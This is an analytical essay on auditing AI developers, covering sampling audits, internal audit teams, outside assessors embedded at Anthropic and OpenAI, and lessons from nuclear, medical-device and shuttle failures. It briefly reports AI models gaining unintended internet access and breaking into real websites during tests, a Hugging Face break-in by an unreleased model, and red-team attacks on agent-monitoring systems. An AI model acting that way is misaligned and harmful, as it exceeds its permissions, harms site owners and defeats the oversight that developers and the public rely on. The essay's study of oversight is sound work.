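| Share of traffic without the safeguard | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a case |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A sample of 300 exchanges works about as well for a billion exchanges as for a million, so even a very large developer can afford this kind of audit. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a missing safeguard every time. If the auditor recognises it only 80% of the time, finding a fault that affects 1% of exchanges takes 373 checks instead of 299.

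A bigger problem is that the auditor's list of systems may be incomplete. Suppose it contains the public app, the service for software developers and the tools for staff, but omits the platform for contractors, which has no classifiers. The auditor would not discover this by sampling from the list, however large the sample. After 300 checks with no failures, the auditor could report with 95% confidence that less than 1% of traffic lacked the safeguard, but that estimate would cover only the three listed systems, and the share across the whole company could be much higher.

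Anthropic's classifier gap was a fault of this kind, because the February report left out the contractors' platforms. The method that Gomez and colleagues describe might not have helped, because auditors who build their list from the company's own account of its risks can miss whatever that account leaves out.

A better list would draw on records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as vendor contracts, login credentials and bills for computing power. If the servers handled a billion exchanges in a month and the listed systems account for only 940 million, the auditor should look for the other 60 million. The auditor should then test each system separately. A random sample of all traffic might include nothing from a small platform, but if that platform has no classifiers, the first check on it will find the fault.

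It also matters whether the auditor looks for a missing control or for the harm it allows. According to Mowshowitz, Claude models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and three incidents involved breaking into real websites. If each incident occurred in a single run, an auditor who read 300 of those runs at random would have had about a 0.6% chance of finding one. The auditor would have done much better to try opening an outside web page from the test environment.

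### Objections

A fair objection to internal audit is that hardly anyone is qualified to do it. Schuett found few candidates who knew both AI and internal audit, and suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in audit. The shortage matters most for audits of the models themselves, and less for audits of systems and decisions, where ordinary security and audit skills transfer well. For example, finding the classifier gap required a complete list of platforms and the persistence to check each one, but not expertise in biology or machine learning.

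Capture is harder to prevent because auditors work alongside the managers they judge, and Schuett notes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. AI companies add to the difficulty by often paying staff partly in shares. Anthropic does not allow the outside organisations that review its Risk Reports to hold a financial interest in the company, but an internal auditor with ordinary employee shares would have one. A developer could pay its auditors in cash and let the board set their pay, but it would still need outside reviewers to check whether the auditors had stayed independent.

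Internal audits take a modest amount of auditors' time. In their sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days for auditing tests of cyber abilities, 100 for classifiers and 80 for incident response. These three important audits would together take one person a little over a working year, though a full plan would contain more. The larger burden falls on the engineers and safety staff who have to answer questions and find documents. Schuett thinks a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months.

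Developers release major models roughly every 110 days, so a full audit before each release would be impractical. Auditors could instead examine the release process once a year and check a few past releases in detail. They would interrupt a current release only if they found a serious fault. Such a delay is a benefit of auditing, although it would also help the company's competitors.

The strongest objection to an internal audit team is probably that it can create false comfort. Directors who receive a clean audit report may ask fewer questions, and a company can advertise its audit team without giving it much power. Schuett expects the first developer with such a team to gain most of the publicity, which gives developers a reason to set one up but not to make it effective. Auditors can reduce the danger by listing in each report the systems they did not test, the records they could not see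 and the previously reported problems that managers have not fixed.

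## What outside assessors check

A company can influence its own auditors through pay, promotion and friendship, but it has less influence over people who work for someone else. Outside assessors do three jobs at frontier developers. Some check whether a company followed its own procedures, and others judge whether its analysis of a risk is convincing. Since August 2026, a few have also worked inside the companies, where they can see how staff train, test and monitor models. A company can do well on one check and badly on another. For example, Anthropic might publish a Risk Report on time and send it to all the right people, even though its estimate of the risk is wrong.

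### The yearly compliance review

In its RSP, Anthropic promises a yearly third-party review of procedure. The reviewer could check whether the last two Risk Reports came out within six months of each other, whether the board received its quarterly updates on noncompliance reports, and whether at least 200 employees saw the unredacted text. These questions mostly have yes-or-no answers that can be checked against dated records, so the work shouldn't take long.

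Anthropic has made this promise since version 2.0 of the RSP, in October 2024, so it should have commissioned at least one outside review by now, and probably two. There is no public sign that it has completed any. Its log of policy changes up to May 2026 describes shortfalls from the company's own 2024 review, but no outside review.

Anthropic has no duty to publish the results of a review or even to announce that one took place, so the lack of an announcement doesn't establish a breach. It could clear up whether a review happened by naming the reviewer and the date on its website. A published review could also settle disputes like the one over Claude Mythos Preview, since the reviewer could ask when the launch partners first got access.

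### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk analyses

Anthropic has been much more open about outside reviews of its reasoning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as practice for obligations that the RSP might later impose. To review it, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

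METR then reviewed two of Anthropic's reports from February 2026, in both their original and revised versions. One was a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR (2026) assessed the versions from 11 February and 3 March. The other was the Risk Report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) published both reviews of that section in May and expected Anthropic to update the public text in line with the revision.

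METR recommends that readers use its original review of the automated research section, because it covers what Anthropic first wrote. This is sensible, since a review of the first version is better evidence of how well Anthropic assesses risk without help. A review of the corrected text shows whether the final argument holds up.

The sharpest disagreement so far concerns Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

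METR had read the private version of Anthropic's report, which was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

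METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". METR has the better argument, because although 1.97 is less than two, nobody can measure research speed precisely enough for the difference to mean anything. An outsider who had read only the public version could not have raised this objection.

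### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic did not have to commission these reviews. Its RSP requires outside review only for heavily redacted Risk Reports on models past the automated research threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each decide that a report is too heavily redacted. But only Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold.

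This is a weakness because Anthropic's own decision about the threshold determines whether an outsider must examine its reasoning. If Anthropic wrongly decided that a model was just below the threshold, the review that might have caught the mistake would not be required. METR's doubts about the August report make this a realistic concern, since the threshold depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed.

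The LTBT can get around the problem by requesting a review itself, a power it gained on 29 April 2026. It must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The trust had apparently not requested a review of the August report. METR reviewed two sections of that report, but describes its work on the automated research section as part of a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The trust can ask for a private review, so the public might not learn of a request.

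In a formal review, Anthropic must give the reviewer the Risk Report, redacted only where the law requires it or to protect the company's legal rights. The reviewer comments on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, explains any disagreements, and recommends ways to reduce the risk. The reviewer also judges whether Anthropic's redactions to the public version were reasonable, and can criticise how the company behaved during the review.

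The formal review starts only after Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic then gives the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, sends it to the reviewer within a week, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. If the reviewer found a serious mistake, Anthropic might already have been relying on the faulty analysis for five weeks. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

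METR's voluntary reviews of the August report took longer. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 67 days after Anthropic released the report, and its review of the automated research section on 5 November, 83 days after the release. Anthropic can publish a new Risk Report after three months, so a review that takes 83 days may appear just before the report it covers goes out of date.

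### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers used to work mainly with models that were close to release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model miss a lot, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on whether staff monitor it and how they respond to warnings. The Hugging Face break-in supports Apollo's argument because it happened during OpenAI's own testing and involved an unreleased model.

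In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise that month.

Anthropic announced in October that METR's access had begun (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio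 and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

The agreements OpenAI signed in November let its four assessors publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | Host | What it examines | Particular limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much AI speeds up research | Anthropic can require some redactions |
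| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | What staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
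| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

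Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated reason that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than undisclosed redactions because readers know what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence they can't see.

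OpenAI's published terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December 2026, that is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including the models' raw reasoning, as well as selected tests and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI must approve the participants and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish a record of the requests OpenAI declines.

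The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most important restriction on Transluce. If a model like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face break-in failed Transluce's tests, the public report could not include the result. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would still see the result because it receives the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

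Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people worked within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But if an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off the monitoring during a training run, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from publication of a mistaken remark, but it also gives the company a lot of control over what its staff's testimony can prove.

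Apollo's contact with staff is limited too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact the assessors but whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

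Von Arx is right that this falls short of what Altman promised, because an employee who wanted to warn Apollo about a manager would know that the company would hear of the conversation. The assessments could still be valuable. Mowshowitz calls the four groups credible and their investigations worthwhile, even though he thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He is less sure that Goodfire's work counts as independent assessment, because it looks to him much like contract work for OpenAI.

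An assessor that depends on a developer's fees has more reason to soften its findings, but this is less of a concern with METR and Transluce. METR, which is funded by donations, took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment apart from free use of the models. Transluce is taking nothing from OpenAI except computing power, equipment and workspace.

### How much assurance the arrangements give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing outside audits. An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance. It typically lasts a few weeks and covers a particular AI system, and the auditors can query several versions of the model and see a small amount of non-public information. An AAL-2 audit gives moderate assurance and takes at least several months. The auditors examine the company's practices as well as its systems. They have partial access to the systems' inner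 workings and see extensive internal documents. The audit also includes interviews with staff from several departments and some continuous monitoring.

The two higher levels require deeper and more continuous checking. At AAL-4, the auditors' conclusions should hold even if the company tried to deceive them.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has assigned its arrangements to these levels, but the published terms allow a rough placement.

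| Arrangement | Relevant features | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Unredacted documents, written answers and interviews, on one report | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 |
| METR inside Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Close to AAL-2, on one subject |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Four months and unreleased models, but restricted contact with staff | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
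| Transluce inside OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected tests and models' raw reasoning | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 |

METR's work at Anthropic falls short of a full AAL-2 audit mainly because its scope was narrow. METR could have judged the speed of research correctly without learning whether the classifiers worked or whether the board received its quarterly updates. None of the four arrangements comes near AAL-4, because the assessors depend on the company to show them complete records.

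Shorter visits can also test directly whether a particular control works, which a review of a company's written argument can't do. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities.

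### Whether outsiders can replace internal audit

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

The worry about closeness is reasonable, though METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the August report is evidence that METR will criticise the company. Anthropic could reduce the worry by applying the RSP's rules for formal reviewers to all outside assessors working inside the company. Those rules exclude anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic, or with a family member, romantic partner or housemate there.

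Staffing is a bigger limitation. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 140 working days, which METR spent mostly on one question. Gomez and colleagues allowed twice as many days for just three audits in their sample plan for an internal audit team. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably hire more people, but it also works with OpenAI and other developers.

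Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can presumably withdraw the invitation. Withdrawing it would be embarrassing, particularly because Anthropic and other companies promised in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the risk of embarrassment protects METR's access less than a legal right would.

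Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a serious objection to treating METR's reviews of risk analyses like audits of financial accounts. It is a much weaker objection to checks on procedure, since an assessor can find out whether the board received a report without a mature science of AI risk. The yearly compliance review is therefore probably the easiest of these checks to do well, but it is the only one without public results.

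Outsiders also find it hard to make a company respond. In a formal review under Anthropic's RSP, the reviewer must recommend ways to reduce risk and has 30 days to comment, but Anthropic doesn't have to reply. Its Risk Reports don't have to cover its response to earlier reviewers either. Anthropic does sometimes respond, as when it revised its February analysis. At OpenAI, Transluce's findings will at least reach the SSC, which can require safeguards, but the published terms set no deadline for the committee or the company to respond.

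An internal auditor would follow up on a fault until it was fixed. Outside assessors who leave after six weeks can't easily do that, and those who stay longer may have no right to see whether the company acted. They may also be examining areas that don't include the fault. None of the subjects announced for METR, Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire would naturally have led them to the contractors' platforms where Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were not running.

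Outside assessors can tell the public what they found, which is a large advantage. Internal auditors normally report only to the board, so the public would have no way of knowing if the directors ignored them. The two kinds of assessor would work best together. After METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, for example, an internal auditor could have assigned each one an owner and a deadline, then tested the fixes. METR could have returned six months later, repeated the attacks and published how many still worked.

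## How other hazardous industries correct and learn from failures

US nuclear plants and medical device makers have to check that their own fixes worked. These rules are older and more detailed than anything AI developers have promised, and there is a long record of how well plants and manufacturers have followed them.

### Corrective action in US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, sets 18 criteria for quality assurance in Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations. Criterion XVI, on corrective action, requires plants to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as malfunctions and defective equipment. If a condition is significant, the plant must also determine its cause, act to prevent it from recurring, and report the condition, cause and corrective action to management.

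The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), a procedure for inspectors, describes what a good corrective action programme looks like. If a backup cooling pump fails to start during a test, for example, staff record the failure and promptly tell the control room, where operators decide whether the pump still counts as working and what they must do if it doesn't. The plant then grades the problem by its importance to safety. A faded label might only need replacing, but a failed safety pump could be a significant condition, in which case staff should look for the root cause.

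If the cause is the wrong grease, staff check whether other pumps contain it, which is called an extent-of-condition review. They may also check the "extent of cause", meaning other faults that the same cause could have produced. For example, if a clerk ordered the grease from an outdated list, other parts ordered from that list could be wrong too. Criterion XVI mentions neither check, but inspectors look for both. After a plant has had several significant problems, inspectors make their own assessment of both the extent of condition and the extent of cause, under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021).

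EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, warns that the need for an extent-of-condition review sometimes becomes clear only during the cause analysis, or even after the repair has begun. A company that considers whether to do a review only on the day it finds the fault may therefore miss the need for one.

For significant conditions, the plant tracks the corrective action until it is complete and then reviews whether it worked. If it didn't, the plant has to develop a new one. A plant that postpones a repair should assess the risk of waiting and compensate for that risk in the meantime.

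Appendix B also requires quality assurance staff to have enough independence from "cost and schedule" to identify problems and verify that solutions are in place. Auditors can't have direct responsibility for the area they audit, and they must check deficient areas again where necessary. But they report their results to the managers of the audited area, so the rule is weaker in this respect than the internal audit profession's standards, under which findings go to the board.

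The NRC checks all this from outside. Its inspectors look for trends twice a year and follow up seven to nine selected problems at each site every year, and a team periodically assesses the whole programme. The NRC used to budget about 250 hours for a team inspection every two years (NRC, 2023). Since September 2026 it has budgeted 64 to 81 hours for one every three years, which cuts the average from about 125 hours a year to between 21 and 27.

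Appendix B may soon become optional. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a streamlined alternative, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The alternative would let plants match the amount of quality assurance to the importance of the equipment, and would reduce the NRC's oversight of suppliers. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final rule for February 2027. Supporters can argue that a rule from 1970 fits modern practice poorly and that a plant's own programme should be the main check on quality. But outsiders could take longer to notice a programme in slow decline.

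### Corrective action for medical devices

On 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its quality rule for medical devices with one that incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, as the FDA's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)* (2026) explains. ISO 13485 belongs to the same broad family as ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, but device makers selling in the US have to follow ISO 13485 by law.

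Suppose a hospital complains that the alarm did not sound on an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein. Under the standard, the manufacturer reviews the complaint, determines the cause, and decides what it must do to prevent a recurrence. It carries out the fix without undue delay and verifies that the fix has not made the device less safe. For instance, a software update that made the alarm more sensitive might drain the battery. Finally, the manufacturer reviews whether the fix worked.

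The check for new harm is particularly useful. Criterion XVI does not include one, although another part of Appendix B requires plants to review design changes as carefully as the original design.

If faulty pumps have already reached hospitals, the manufacturer may have to recall them. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, and Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The manufacturer must then check that customers got the recall notice and acted on it. Depending on the danger, it may have to contact every customer who received the product, a sample of 10% or 2%, or none.

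| Step | US nuclear plants | Medical device makers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Plants grade each problem; significant ones get the full process | Effort must be proportionate to the effects; the FDA puts recalls in three classes |
| Cause | Compulsory for significant conditions | Part of the corrective action procedure |
| Extent of condition | Expected by inspectors, though absent from Criterion XVI | No separate step, but makers have to trace affected products and address potential faults |
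| Proof that the fix worked | Effectiveness review for significant conditions | Effectiveness review, plus a check for new harm; contact with customers in recalls |

The FDA changed how it inspects medical device manufacturers on the day its new rule took effect. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026) notes that the agency dropped an inspection guide it had used for decades. The old rule had also exempted manufacturers' internal audit and management review reports from inspection, and the new one ended that exemption. Inspectors can now see whether a company already knew about a fault. Manufacturers reasonably worry that auditors will write less frankly if a regulator may read their reports, and AI developers would probably raise the same objection.

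### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio happened to find a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten into the metal. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the cavity had an area of 20 to 30 square inches and went through the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the pressure.

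According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry had already considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and concluded that it was unlikely, because plants would detect a leaking nozzle before the lid suffered serious damage. The NRC agreed. That reasoning depended on each plant's inspections, and staff at Davis-Besse had left hardened boric acid on the lid, where it hid the metal underneath.

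The plant had a formal corrective action programme throughout, and staff noticed several symptoms. Filters on the radiation monitors kept clogging with fine rust, so staff changed them more often. Boric acid kept fouling the air coolers inside the reactor building, so staff kept cleaning them. These corrections made the symptoms easier to manage. Managers repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, staff showed an NRC inspector a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid.

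The NRC set up a task force to examine its own part in the failure. The task force concluded that the NRC, the plant and the industry had not properly followed up on experience from other reactors, that the plant had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had not put together information it already had. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two.

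One result was a change to the NRC's inspection procedure. Since 2003, inspectors have paid more attention to long-standing problems, and they now look back at least five years for some of the cases they choose. A plant can handle each clogged filter correctly and still miss a pattern that develops over years.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning in *Organizational Learning* (1978). In single-loop learning, people correct an error while keeping the organisation's existing goals, policies and assumptions. In double-loop learning, they change the goals, policies or assumptions that produced the error. Single-loop learning resembles a thermostat turning on the heating when a room falls below 20°C, while double-loop learning begins with someone asking whether the room needs to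 be at 20°C.

Corrective action can involve single-loop or double-loop learning. If Davis-Besse's engineers had traced the rust to a cracked nozzle and repaired the nozzle, they would have removed a cause, but that would still have been single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would have required them to question the 1993 assumption that plants would always detect a leak in time.

Most faults need only the first loop, and a company that reconsidered its basic assumptions after every late test would get very little done. The second loop is needed when similar faults keep returning after repairs that seemed good. Argyris thought organisations often avoid it because questioning a policy can embarrass whoever wrote it, and people learn not to raise the subject. He and Schön based their theory largely on case studies and their work with organisations. The theory is useful for classifying a company's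 response, but it doesn't predict which companies will have fewer accidents.

### Normalisation of deviance

An organisation can also change its assumptions for the worse. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

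Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, so the first case was unexpected. They analysed it, found what looked like a safety margin, and judged the risk acceptable. When damage occurred again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, including the formal procedures for accepting a risk, although many people had assumed that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the launch schedule. An auditor who checked only whether the paperwork was complete might have found little wrong.

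The same thing happened with the shuttle's insulating foam. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. NASA's design requirements did not allow foam to come off and hit the shuttle, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off in more than 80% of the 79 missions for which there were pictures. Managers had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. After a large piece came off in October 2002, NASA told staff to find the cause and a remedy, but it extended the deadline past Columbia's launch in January 2003.

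Both double-loop learning and normalised deviance can end with a changed rule, so the change alone doesn't show which has occurred. Anthropic's decision to double the interval between its evaluations after missing a deadline could be either. Learning is the more likely explanation if the organisation had evidence for the new limit besides the fact that nothing bad had happened yet. If NASA's engineers had decided in advance how much O-ring damage would stop the flights, the next exception would have been harder to accept.

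Vaughan wrote with the benefit of hindsight. Most anomalies that engineers accept are harmless, and a programme that stopped for every one would never launch. But gradual acceptance can be seen in the records. The NRC suggests that its inspectors look for decisions to use faulty parts as they are, relaxed acceptance criteria, shrinking safety margins and repeated repairs of the same equipment.

### Evidence from hospitals, rockets and airlines

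*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson's study of drug errors in eight hospital units, gave early evidence against judging organisations by their error counts. Detected errors ranged from about 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days. Edmondson had expected well-led teams to have fewer errors, but the units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly tended to have more detected errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed staff. The units he judged most open about mistakes generally had the most detected errors.

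Edmondson attributed the difference to nurses in the open units being more willing to report errors. Eight units are too few to establish this firmly, and some of the units with high counts may really have made more mistakes. Still, a tenfold difference in detected errors clearly can't be read as a tenfold difference in safety. Similarly, differences in how many faults AI developers disclose can't be read as differences in how safe they are.

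In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used records of orbital rocket launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004 to estimate how the chance that a launch would fail depended on the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned from it.

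Launches suit this kind of study because almost everyone agrees on whether a launch worked. The results are still observational, so other changes that followed a failure, such as a bigger budget, may explain part of the improvement. The study suggests that a company that hasn't yet had a serious accident won't learn much from a run of successes.

Airlines have many small failures to learn from. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that airlines whose earlier mishaps had more varied causes later had lower accident rates. The paper argues that varied causes prompt a deeper investigation, whereas a series of similar mishaps invites a simple answer such as blaming the pilot. The benefit was mostly limited to specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and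 from improvements in technology.

None of these studies tested whether setting up a reporting system makes an organisation safer, and later research on hospitals is discouraging. Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015) and found some evidence of single-loop learning, such as changes to a ward's procedures, but little evidence of better results for patients and almost no evidence of double-loop learning. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues found no association between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates.

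Weak remedies may be part of the reason. In *Are Root Cause Analyses Recommendations Effective and Sustainable?* (2018), Peter Hibbert and colleagues examined 1,137 recommendations from 227 investigations of serious incidents at hospitals in Victoria, Australia. They classed only 8% of the recommendations as strong, meaning changes such as redesigned equipment that don't rely on people remembering to be careful. Another 48% were weak, such as extra training and new written policies.

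These studies suggest that the benefit of reporting depends mostly on what happens after someone files a report. Hospitals still need reports, because they can't fix faults they don't know about. An AI developer that opened an anonymous hotline and answered each confirmed report with a reminder to staff would probably get results similar to those of these hospitals.

### Signs of a working system

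Outsiders can't easily see whether a company learns from its failures, but they can count some of the things that should change if it does. The measures below draw on the NRC's inspection procedure and the research above.

| Measure | Worrying result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to closure | Serious faults stay open for months | Staff may close a fault when they promise a fix, not when they have tested it |
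| Repeat faults | The same cause produces another fault after the repair | Staff may describe the second fault differently, so nobody connects them |
| Overdue actions | Managers extend deadlines without assessing the risk | Generous first deadlines keep the figure low |
| Who found the fault | Inspectors or customers find faults that staff missed | A company with few outside inspections will look good |
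| Effectiveness reviews | Staff skip them, or find a failed fix and take no further action | A reviewer may check only that the work was done |
| Faults reported by each team | One team reports none | The team may really have had none |

Average closure times can hide serious faults that stay open. Suppose a company closes nine minor faults in seven days each but leaves one serious fault open for a year. The median time to closure is seven days, which looks excellent. The age of the oldest serious fault would be much more informative, and a company could publish it without describing the fault.

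Many internal reports of small problems at a nuclear plant are usually a good sign. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats a lack of them from one part of a plant as a possible warning that staff there aren't recording minor faults. But a sudden rise in the allegations staff take to the NRC, for instance to twice the industry average, is a bad sign, because people who trust the internal system have less reason to go outside it.

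NRC inspectors can also ask workers whether recording a problem is worth their time, whether they hear back, and whether a supervisor has to approve the entry. These questions could have exposed problems with the corrective action programme at a research reactor run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where a fuel element was damaged in February 2021. Gahan (2023), in *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation*, describes how the programme's failure had led staff to see it as "at best, a paperwork exercise". The NRC ordered the reactor's operators to rebuild the programme. Gahan also notes that research reactors can't afford a programme on the scale of a power plant's. A small AI developer may likewise need a simpler design.

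### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI developers have had few serious accidents, so it is hard to tell whether a fix has worked by waiting to see if the failure recurs. Suppose a type of fault occurs at random, twice a year on average, and the company makes a repair that does nothing. There is still about a 37% chance that the fault won't recur in the next six months. That chance falls to 5% only after about 18 months, and at the current pace the company would have released about five major models by then.

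Minor faults are more common than accidents. A nuclear plant typically records thousands of problems a year, nearly all of them trivial, and AI developers could collect similar data from failed tests, missed alerts and blocked requests. Developers can also test a repair directly by recreating the conditions that caused the fault. Both methods would give them evidence much sooner than waiting for another accident.

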